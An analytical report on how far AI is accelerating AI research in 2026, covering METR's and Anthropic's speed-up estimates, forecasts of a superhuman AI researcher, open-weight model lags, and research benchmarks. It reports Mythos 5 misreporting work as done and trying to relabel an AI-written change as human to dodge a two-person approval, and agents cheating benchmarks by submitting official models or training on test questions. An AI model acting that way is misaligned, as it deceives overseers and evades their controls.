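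By August the acceleration condition was close to being met, and may already have been. Anthropic told the public that the speed-up from AI was large but still less than twofold. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a private version of its risk report was less definite. The central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

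Anthropic nevertheless reached the same verdict on Mythos 5.1 in September and on Mythos 5.2 in November. The November decision came days after METR's assessment. Mowshowitz (2026) objected to Anthropic's decision in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2" (Autonomy Threat Model 2 is Anthropic's name for this category of risk). Cotra also concludes that Anthropic has crossed the acceleration threshold. Anthropic told prospective investors in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

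The dispute may be partly about what has to double. In the Mythos 5 card, Anthropic looked for a doubling attributable to AI, and METR's central figures imply that AI accounts for a factor of only 1.7. As Cotra reads the July policy, overall progress has to double and AI has to be a plausible cause. METR's estimate of about two for overall progress would meet that test. The baselines also differ, since Anthropic's policy uses the fastest sustained pace before AI mattered much, while METR uses the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025.

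### Tests of the models themselves

These objections concern acceleration, but on substitution METR's tests broadly support Anthropic. In June 2026, METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, including research tasks, and the model solved some that no publicly available model had solved. It occasionally misread subtle instructions, and on a more open-ended research task it made poor choices about which measures of success to pursue and which information to prioritise. METR judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier projects lasting several weeks, but the tasks were too easy to establish an upper limit on its abilities.

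In its summary on Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September 2026, METR relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR also ran a few tests of its own. In one, called Sunlight, an agent does open-ended research and writes it up. Another tests reasoning about conceptual arguments. A third, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, is a constrained version of a popular competition to train a small language model to a fixed standard as quickly as possible.

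The speedrun resembles real AI research in that a competitor has to think of a change to the training method, write the code, run it and see whether it helps. *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, by the AI company Prime Intellect, reports results from a different version that concentrates on the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's weights during training. In 153 autonomous runs by 18 models, Anthropic's Fable 5 did best, closing 82% of the gap between the starting point and the human record in just under nine days. Opus 5, also from Anthropic, closed 54%, and both models are older than Mythos 5.1.

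METR thought Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable results, mainly because of its own speedrun results and information from Anthropic. METR was uncertain, but thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. It formed this view by 23 September 2026, based on an early version of the model and before it had finished its longer investigation at Anthropic.

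An agent that excels at the speedrun could be very good at one stage of research and still need people for the stages before and after it. The competition supplies the goal and a clear score, and each training run is small enough to repeat many times. In a frontier laboratory, researchers have to decide what to optimise, and a change that helps a small model may not help a large one.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the research abilities of publicly available models are becoming harder to measure as they improve. METR has begun to ask about a model's effect on the laboratory as well as what it can do alone. For Opus 5.5, in September 2026, METR asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. Any such speed-up depends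 on Anthropic's staff and chips as well as on the model, so the same weights would produce a smaller one elsewhere. Peter Wildeford, quoted by Mowshowitz, guesses that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times more computing power than the public does.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimates that its agents completed on their own 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, or about $600,000 over a 250-day working year.

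These percentages do not translate directly into a speed-up, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over and have to check the results and redo the failures. Even if agents did 46% of all research work instantly, the partial-automation formula would limit the overall speed-up to about 1.9 times. OpenAI does not regard its models as a replacement for its researchers. In September it said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", and it hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that at about the same time OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and asked for mandatory safety rules.

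Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

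The three accounts measure different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. An agent can complete twice as many short tasks without doubling the pace of research if people spend the time they save waiting for experiments or checking the agent's work. Google DeepMind and METR both look at capability over time, but they attribute rises to different causes, and outsiders cannot test either attribution. METR attributes most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI, based on evidence it cannot publish, while Google DeepMind attributes its one above-trend result to other causes.

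Kavukcuoglu's remark could also be consistent with the October finding. If AI supplies the extra effort that harder problems require, it can be a major cause of progress even though progress has not sped up. Alternatively, the laboratory may have changed in the weeks between the two, or Kavukcuoglu may have used the term loosely.

Some of the difference is probably real. Anthropic may have handed more of its research to AI than Google DeepMind has, or may have had better models for it. METR's lower estimate of 1.4 for all developers together also suggests that Anthropic's doubling is not typical of the industry. This matters for public models because, if similar models speed up one laboratory a great deal and another hardly at all, a public model with the same abilities would not be enough to reproduce Anthropic's result.

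### What still needs people

Two studies from August 2026 show that AI agents' success at research depends heavily on whether someone has already defined the problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic, trying to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents succeeded on all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. All ten failures were measurable, so the agents could try something, see the score and try again.

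Baig, Joren and Benton tested research judgement in *TASTE*. They gave models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and the paper's estimate of 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

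With only 92 pairs, a model guessing at random would quite often score 45% or 55%, so the differences between models mean little. The gap between 60% and 77% is harder to attribute to chance. Experts also disagree about what makes good research, as the 77% shows, and a proposal they prefer might still fail. But newer models did no better on this test, even though models improved greatly at mathematics and coding in the same months. Judgement about research may not improve automatically with other abilities, perhaps because training rewards it less directly.

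Another weakness is reliability in everyday work. Anthropic looked for errors in 886 uses of a nearly final version of Mythos 5 by its staff. In 41 cases the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. In one incident, an employee asked it to monitor a software release. The model reported that all was well after searching for only one type of error, while about 77,000 errors of another type accumulated. In another, a code change needed approval from two people because an AI agent had written it. The model tried to relabel the author as human so that only one approval would be needed, but a permission check stopped it.

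More computation could reduce most of these failures, for instance by running a second agent to check the first one's claims. Poor research judgement is harder to fix this way, because the second agent may have no better judgement than the first. A laboratory can compensate by testing more ideas and keeping whatever works, but this uses up experiment compute. Weak judgement would therefore hold back a group with a public model and few chips more than it would Anthropic or OpenAI, which have the compute to test more bad ideas.

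### The AI Futures Project's forecast

METR's findings led the AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, to sharply bring forward its forecasts of when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive. This is roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without any AI. Earlier, in August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) had changed the forecasts only slightly. At that time Kokotajlo, who expected the superhuman AI researcher soonest, gave even odds that it would arrive before 2029.

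By 10 November, all the authors of the new update expected it in 2027, provided that nobody slows development substantially on purpose. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would outperform top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The METR assessment was their largest single reason. Even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. They supported the new forecast with several calculations:

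| Method | Predicted arrival of a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the changes in how much of Anthropic's work AI does at each level of autonomy | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rise in the research speed-up per point of capability | July or December 2027 |
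| Tom Davidson's simple model, assuming a software-driven explosion | During 2027 |
| The group's full model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

The agreement is weaker support than it appears, because the methods share much of their evidence. Most of them use METR's estimate, figures from Anthropic, or both, so an error in those would shift several dates at once. The earliest date is also the most fragile. It is based only on the small minority of one model's runs that reached the present situation. When the group also required those runs to match a speed-up of only 1.2 in May, the predicted arrival moved later. The group has examined why its model was wrong but has not reached firm conclusions.

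The forecast also depends on the models' research judgement, and the evidence on this conflicts. In the typical run behind the February date, AI already had the judgement of a median researcher in September 2026. The *TASTE* results suggest that models were still well below the experts who labelled its proposals. Both could be right, because *TASTE* covers only safety proposals and the median researcher at a laboratory may have worse judgement than those experts. If the models' judgement is weaker than the forecast assumes, full automation would probably come later, even if coding and experiments continue to speed up.

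All these dates assume that laboratories keep training stronger models. If they stopped now, they would still have models that appear to have sped up AI progress by more than half, at least at Anthropic. Nobody has shown how much larger that speedup could become with better harnesses and more delegation.

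## How far public models trail the frontier

At the start of December 2026, the strongest model anyone could download was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot offered it through its own service from 23 October and later released the weights on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, as TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported on 5 November. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is the company's July model, Kimi K3, with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task.

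### Days and points

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag in days. For each major open-weight model, the lag runs from the day a publicly available proprietary model first scored at least as high to the day the open model's weights became public. The scores come from the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of the tests and the ability of the models together. This allows comparisons between models released years apart, even if they took partly different tests.

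Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days before Kimi's weights came out on 4 November. This lag grows by one day every day until someone releases a better public model, so by 3 December it was 93 days.

The lag is therefore smallest on release day. Suppose a new leading public model appears every 100 days, roughly the interval between Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, and each one is 64 days behind when its weights come out. The lag then grows from 64 days to 164 by the next release and averages 114 days, so a two-month lag at release is consistent with an average lag of nearly four months.

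The leading US open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 177 days before 3 December. Ergo's weights came out on 1 December, so it was already 175 days behind at release.

The gap in points measures how far a public model is behind the best released proprietary model. On 3 December, that was Claude Fable 5.2 with 368, which put Kimi 31 points behind and Ergo 45. Ergo's lag was almost twice as long as Kimi's, but its gap in points was only about one and a half times as large. The lag depends on when a proprietary model first reached the public model's score, so later progress at the frontier doesn't change it. If Fable 5.2 had scored 500, Kimi's lag would still have been 93 days.

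If the frontier paused, public models could catch up in points even as their measured lag in time grew. For example, if the frontier stopped at 368 and a public model reached 368 a year after Fable 5.2 came out, the gap in points would be zero, but the lag would be a year, which is longer than it is today.

METR estimates that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before. If so, a three-month lag behind Anthropic represents about as much progress as a six-month lag used to.

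Small differences in score can produce large differences in lag. In Epoch AI's table from May 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released that January, scored 148.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first proprietary model to score higher was OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, so K2.5's lag was just under six months. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had scored 147.3. If K2.5 had scored one point lower, its lag would have been measured from o3 and would have been more than nine months. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for K2.5 runs from about 145 to 155, so the lag of any single model is only approximate.

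### The estimates as a series

Epoch AI reduces this problem by averaging over several models. Its average was three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026.

| Date | Measure | Lag | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI, average for the leading public models | 3 months | About 7 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI, average since January 2026 | 4 months | 8 |
| 4 November 2026 | Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days | – |
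| 3 December 2026 | Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days | 31 (different scale) |

These figures do not show a clear trend. The change from three months to four is small, and the November figure is for one model on the day it was closest to the frontier. Gaps in points are even harder to compare because the scale of Epoch AI's index is arbitrary. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the other scores can shift when it adds models and benchmarks. For example, o3 was about six points below GPT-5 in the October 2025 version but less than three points below it in the May 2026 version.

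Raschka's figures for earlier releases also go up and down. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind when it came out in July 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026.

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, concludes that the time public models take to catch up halves with each era of language models. It divides their history into three eras, each with its own benchmarks. Each era starts when a leading laboratory makes an advance, which the others then work out how to copy. Public models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which the firm treats as the first reliable agent. Three eras are not many, though, and the result depends on which model marks the start. If the latest era begins with OpenAI's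 GPT-5.2, which did better than Opus 4.5 on the firm's own tests, the catch-up took six months.

Lambert (2026) judged in February, in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, that the gap was holding steady at about six months. Lambert works on open models at the research institute Ai2 and is one of their best-known advocates, but thought a continuing lag of six to nine months was by far the most likely outcome. Lambert went above the published averages because, the article argued, public benchmarks are easier to overfit and the leading US laboratories have a better sense of which abilities matter.

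All these figures describe the best public model, which can be well ahead of the next best. In late October, before Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights, Artificial Analysis (2026) scored the model at 46 on the new version of its Intelligence Index. The best models available to download at the time scored 32, less than Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 5.5. Moonshot's decision to publish the weights therefore raised the best public score by 14 points.

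### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the disagreement is about which tests to trust. In one analysis of 17 benchmarks, open-weight models trailed proprietary ones by four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and by eight to ten months on the eight private ones. The lag is the number of months between the first proprietary model and the first open-weight model to reach each of a series of scores on a benchmark, usually spaced five percentage points apart.

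The most likely explanation is that developers tune their models to public tests. They can do this without cheating. Cloutier and colleagues point out that a developer can build practice tasks that closely resemble a benchmark and train on those. Kimi K3 scored higher than Fable 5 on the firm's own tests, but the firm's staff still preferred Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic had built better products around it.

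Some of the difference may come from how people run the private tests. To keep their questions secret, testers often use another company to host the open-weight model instead of the developer's own service. Some of these hosts run the model slightly worse than its developer would, which makes the lag look longer than it is. The two groups of benchmarks also cover different skills.

The new Artificial Analysis index shows how much the measured gap depends on the choice of tests. The company changed five of the nine tests, so that 60% of the index now comes from tests with private questions or answers. K3.1 Pro's gap to the leader, Claude Opus 5.5, then grew from 3 points to 12. Tuning to public tests could explain part of the increase, but the new tests are also harder and cover different work.

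The coding results show a similar contrast. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, where agents complete tasks in a computer terminal and automated tests check the results, K3.1 Pro scored 67%, the highest of any model and slightly above the 65.7% Moonshot had reported. On FrontierCode 2.0, a private benchmark that grades software changes by whether the project's maintainers would accept them, Opus 5.5 scored 46%. The best open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 28%, so K3.1 Pro did no better than that.

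Public models sometimes do well on private tests. In July, Kimi K3 ranked second, behind Fable 5, on a fully private benchmark of office work such as spreadsheets and presentations, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). It took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8.

The estimates also leave out models that only the laboratories can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the company released Fable. On that assumption, Anthropic had a model at the level Ergo reached in December more than nine months before Ergo did.

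Open-weight developers also finish training a model before they release it, so the true lag is longer than the gap between release dates only by the extra time proprietary laboratories wait. This extra lead matters more for AI research than for most uses, because the laboratories' own researchers can work with a model before its release.

### Longer lags in some skills

Researchers have studied the lag most closely in hacking. In October, Barry calculated for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best public model for hacking, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored as well as proprietary models had six to seven months earlier. That lag is two or three months longer than Epoch AI's general average. Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning from photographs of half-built furniture, according to its list of work on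 open-weight models.

The earlier estimate of four to seven months comes from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* attributes the range to task length. On 70 narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, from June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, from February. On a simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, from the previous November. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

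AI research also consists of long projects, so a public model that falls further behind as tasks get longer might be worse at research than you would expect from its general score. But AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked a hacking skill or because it could not keep a long plan going. AISI had few long simulations to compare and warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities.

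A model can be close to the frontier overall but far behind it in hacking. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind overall, but The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that British and US government testers found it far behind the leading US models at offensive hacking.

Developers can also hold a skill back on purpose. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training data before the release. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, the released model solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version trained with the material and 33.3% for Kimi K3. Moonshot's choice therefore accounts for part of K3.1 Pro's remaining lag in this skill, though the model is still far better than Kimi K3. The cuts do not explain Barry's figure,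 which is for a different company's model.

Hacking ability also spread after a developer had restricted access to it. In spring 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because it could build complete cyberattacks on its own. About five months later, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported that GLM-5.3, which anyone could download, was also strong at building such attacks.

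### From general scores to research ability

None of the general indexes measures how well a model does AI research. Epoch AI's index draws on more than thirty outside leaderboards, and only a few, such as WeirdML, involve building machine-learning systems. Others test creative writing or computer-aided design. Still, AI research uses many general abilities, so a general score is some evidence of how well a model would do it.

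K3.1 Pro and Fable 5.1 have roughly equal general scores. The two are level on the Progress Index, and *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that K3.1 Pro scored 55 and Fable 5.1 scored 53 on the older version of the Intelligence Index. METR doubted that even the stronger Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, so Fable 5.1 seems to be well short of replacing human researchers. K3.1 Pro therefore probably cannot fully automate AI research either.

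The newer tests mostly strengthen this conclusion, because they suggest that K3.1 Pro is weaker than Fable 5.1. On HLE-Diamond, which has 1,000 very difficult questions, K3.1 Pro scored 37% and Fable 5.1 scored 60%. Terminal-Bench-Science, the part of the Artificial Analysis index closest to research, has agents carry out 70 scientific research tasks. K3.1 Pro scored 34% on it, compared with 63% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and 59% for Opus 5.5. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the best model whose weights were already public, scored 13%.

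The inference could fail if K3.1 Pro were much better at AI research than its general score suggests. This is possible, since a large part of AI research is coding. Lambert predicted in February that public models would stay closest to the frontier in coding, because they can be trained on plentiful public code and a computer can check the results. K3.1 Pro's first place on Terminal-Bench 4.0 fits that prediction. But the main weakness of the laboratories' models appears to be research judgement, and there is no evidence that K3.1 Pro's judgement is better. Direct tests on AI research tasks would be better evidence than any general score.

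METR's judgement could also be wrong, or true only of the models as Anthropic was using them at the time. It concerns full automation, which an organisation with skilled staff might not need, so the inference does not show that K3.1 Pro is below the automation threshold for every user.

The comparison also doesn't account for how people may improve a model after its release. Moonshot raised its score on the exploit test from 33.3% to 81% in about three months without pretraining a new model. But it had the staff and computing power for a very large reinforcement learning programme. Exploits are also easy to check, so the same effort might add much less to research ability.

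The conclusion covers only a limited period. Raschka found that several leading public models were two to six months behind the frontier at release. If that continues, a public model as good as Fable 5.2 should appear between January and May 2027. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, so METR's judgement suggests that its public equivalent would also fall short of full automation. There is no such judgement yet about later models.

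## How public models perform on AI research tasks

Kimi K3, the model from which Moonshot made K3.1 Pro, came close to Claude Opus 4.8 on one test in which AI models do AI research, and beat some of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models on another. In both tests, though, the organisers supplied the goal and a way to measure progress. When other researchers gave leading proprietary models an open question in August 2026, the models managed the engineering but failed at the research.

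### Training a small model in ten hours

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests how well an agent can post-train a small model. The agent is given a base model, which has only been pretrained, and told which benchmark to improve it on. It has ten hours, one H100 (an Nvidia data-centre chip) and internet access, but no starter code or training data. It must find or write the data, choose a training method, run it and submit the trained model. It may not train on the test questions or submit a different model.

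There are four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks: competition mathematics, school arithmetic, graduate-level science, coding, creative writing, health advice and function calling (writing correctly formed requests to other software). The overall score is an average weighted toward benchmarks on which ordinary post-training helps less. Without further training, the base models score 7.5%.

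The human baseline is 51.1%, the score of the official versions that the base models' developers post-trained. The comparison is uneven because the developers had teams of experts and thousands of GPU-hours, but wanted a model that was good at everything. The agent has only ten hours, but it can train the model for one benchmark at the expense of its other abilities.

In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma 3 4B at coding. The base model solved none of the first 20 problems. Claude found a public data set, wrote a filter to remove anything resembling the test, and started training on about 203,000 examples. Training timed out after nearly six hours, 38% complete. Claude then cut the data to 20,000 examples and fixed an error caused by a missing file, and the retrained model scored 28.7%. A final training run on 30,000 examples raised the score to 37.3%. The use of Claude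 itself cost $4.62.

In March 2026, public models performed poorly on AI research tasks. The best of them, GLM-5 from Zhipu AI, scored 13.9%, against 23.2% for Claude Opus 4.6. Two older public models, GLM-4.7 and Kimi K2 Thinking, did no better than the untrained models. *TrainExplorer* (2026), by researchers at Alibaba and several Chinese universities, reports more recent results. Clark, in *Import AI 468*, gives the figures for Fable 5 and for Locus, a harness from the start-up Intology.

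| Model and harness | Weights | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Official post-trained versions | – | 51.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 in Locus | Proprietary | 44.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Proprietary | 41.8 |
| GLM-5.2 in TrainExplorer | Open | 39.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | Proprietary | 36.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | Proprietary | 32.9 |
| Kimi K3 in Claude Code | Open | 32.0 |
| GLM-5.2 in Claude Code | Open | 31.7 |
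| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code (March) | Proprietary | 23.2 |
| GLM-5 in OpenCode (March) | Open | 13.9 |
| Untrained base models | – | 7.5 |

The untrained models scored 7.5%. In March, the best public model's improvement over that score was about 41% as large as the best proprietary model's. Kimi K3's improvement was about 71% as large as Fable 5's. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, another public model, did less well, scoring 12.1% in an ordinary harness and 19.6% in one that gave it explicit workflows and rules.

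K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol at both kinds of mathematics, at creative writing and at health advice, but scored 9.7% on function calling, where Sol scored 94.4%. If K3 had matched Sol on function calling, its overall score would have been about 38%, which is higher than Sol's. Function calling is also the benchmark where luck matters most. When Rank and colleagues repeated their runs in March, one agent averaged 31% on it with a standard deviation of 51 points. The published averages therefore don't show whether K3 has a real weakness in function calling or is better at this kind of work than its overall score suggests.

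The public models' scores may reflect only the easier part of the task. Rank and colleagues expected the climb from 7.5% to around 30% to be fairly easy, and in ordinary harnesses, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 had got about that far. Base models fail many questions because they answer in the wrong format, and simple fine-tuning on examples corrects that. Showing the base models a few worked examples, without any training, raises their score to 18.1%. Getting near 50% probably takes reinforcement learning, learning from a stronger model, or a new method.

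### What a better harness and more compute added

GLM-5.2 made more progress when *TrainExplorer* changed the harness. In Claude Code, the model tended to settle on one approach and make small changes to it. On the coding benchmark, it reached its best score after a little over four hours, then spent the rest of the time adjusting the mixture of fine-tuning data without improving that score. It changed the training objective or data source between consecutive training runs only 9.5% of the time.

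In the new harness, one agent uses a library of more than 300 papers on training methods to list strategies that might suit the task. A second agent picks a strategy, a third writes and runs the code, and a fourth compares the result with an earlier attempt. Each experiment changes only one component, so the agents can tell what caused any difference. With this harness, GLM-5.2 switched strategy 37.5% of the time, and its score rose from 31.7% to 39.0%, above Sol's. Nearly half of that gain came from function calling, the least reliable of the seven benchmarks, but its scores on the other six improved too.

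The library of strategies seems to have mattered more than the rule of changing one component at a time. On one of the base models, the full harness scored 37.8%, compared with 32.5% without the library and 34.2% without the rule. The strategies came from published human research, which the developers had screened by citations and venue. GLM-5.2 could evidently use good ideas that it had not come up with itself.

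Locus similarly added about ten points to the score of a proprietary model, Claude Opus 5. According to Intology, the benchmark's authors verified the result. Intology also built a variant of the test without the limit of ten hours on one chip, and Locus scored 51.6% on it using more than 4,000 H100-hours. The standard benchmark uses at most 280 H100-hours for all 28 combinations of model and task. Clark reports that Intology's models collectively beat the official version of Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the four base models.

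If the two versions of the test are comparable, which they may not be, Locus gained about seven points by using more than fourteen times the computing power of the whole standard test. The public model GLM-5.2 seems to have kept up with a proprietary model when there was more time and hardware to use. It scored 42.7% on the variant, only 1.6 points below Claude Opus 4.8.

Some of these gains would be worthless in a research loop because the agents cheated to get them. In March, Kimi K2.5 repeatedly failed to train Qwen3-1.7B and submitted Alibaba's official version instead, which it admitted in a code comment. MiniMax M2.5, another public model, put all 448 questions of the science test into its training data ten times. The benchmark uses another language model to look for such behaviour and gives a flagged run the untrained model's score. Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model and the best agent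 at the time, had the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs.

These results all concern models far smaller than the agents training them. A small model can learn a great deal from text that a larger one finds or writes. A self-improving loop would eventually have to improve models at least as capable as the agent, which is harder because those models would have little to learn from the agent. *TrainExplorer* also leaves open whether its method works on larger models, on many chips at once, or when the aim is a model that is good at everything.

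### Rewriting the training algorithm

*AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could improve the training algorithm. A good data set mostly helps the model trained on it, but a better algorithm can also improve every later model. The benchmark uses ten research repositories, each containing the code for a different kind of training or model modification. These include preference optimisation (teaching a model to favour the better of two answers), unlearning (removing chosen knowledge) and pruning (deleting weights that matter little).

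The agent has four hours on one B300, a newer Nvidia chip, to read a repository, change its code and try out ideas on a quick, approximate measure. It hands in only the code, so it can't succeed by training one lucky model. The organisers then run that code from the beginning for up to twelve hours and score the resulting model with an evaluation the agent could not use.

The ten tasks use different measures, so Chi and colleagues convert each to a scale from 0 to 1. A model that has learned nothing scores 0, the repository's original algorithm scores 0.1, and a perfect result scores 1. A perfect result would be, for example, 100% accuracy or a language model that predicts every word with certainty, so nobody could score 1 on all ten tasks. Human researchers wrote the original algorithms, but there is no human baseline for improving them, because nobody has measured what an expert could add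 in the same four hours.

Claude Opus 5 averaged 0.250, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.191 and Kimi K3 0.174. These averages are not quite fair to the proprietary models, because they include runs at low reasoning effort, and K3 ran only at its highest. At the highest setting for every model, the results are:

| Model | Average of all ten tasks | Average without the puzzle task | Cost of the model's use |
|---|---|---|---|
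| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.245 | 0.162 | $626 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.228 | 0.143 | $346 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.225 | 0.231 | $195 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.174 | 0.180 | $30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.163 | 0.163 | $109 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.139 | 0.155 | $108 |

The models rank very differently on the puzzle task. Its original code trains a small language model to solve board puzzles by reinforcement learning, and the trained model solves 17% of them. The agents that reached 100% dropped reinforcement learning and instead generated large numbers of boards, labelled each step with the best move, and trained the model to imitate those moves. At the highest setting, Sol found this solution, while K3 reached only 18.6%. Opus 5 also missed it at that setting, although it solved every puzzle at three lower settings. Finding the right idea on a given attempt is partly chance, and K3 had one attempt at each task.

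Excluding the puzzles, K3 ranked second, behind Opus 5. Overall, it improved seven of the ten repositories and made three worse. Its largest gain was on pruning, where it reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text, from 53.4 with the original algorithm to 14.3. The best agent reached 13.0. K3's worst result was on ordinary fine-tuning for code, where the trained model's score fell from 12.7% to 9.9%. K3 also cost far less to run than the other models, not counting the cost of the chips used for training.

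Of the 263 submissions that made a change Chi and colleagues could classify, 122 altered how the model learned, though the study is commonly summarized as showing that agents seldom touched the core learning algorithm. The other 141 affected only how the run went, such as its length, its learning rate or which saved copy of the model to keep. Submissions that altered the learning averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the rest. The stronger models made such changes more often, which may explain part of the difference. The share of submissions that altered the learning also rose with reasoning effort, from 8% at the lowest setting to 64% at the highest.

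Kimi K3's scores show that it can improve a training algorithm's results. The classification doesn't include K3, so it is unclear how often it did this by changing the way the model learned.

### Earlier measurements and developers' claims

These results are a large advance on what public models could do in mid-2025, when METR measured the time horizons of six models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the software tasks at which the model succeeds half the time. METR ran each model eight times on 131 tasks, which included machine-learning research engineering and general software work.

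| Model | Release | Time horizon (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B (open) | September 2024 | 5 |
| OpenAI o1 | December 2024 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (open) | December 2024 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (open) | January 2025 | 27 |
| OpenAI o3 | April 2025 | 92 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 (open) | May 2025 | 31 |

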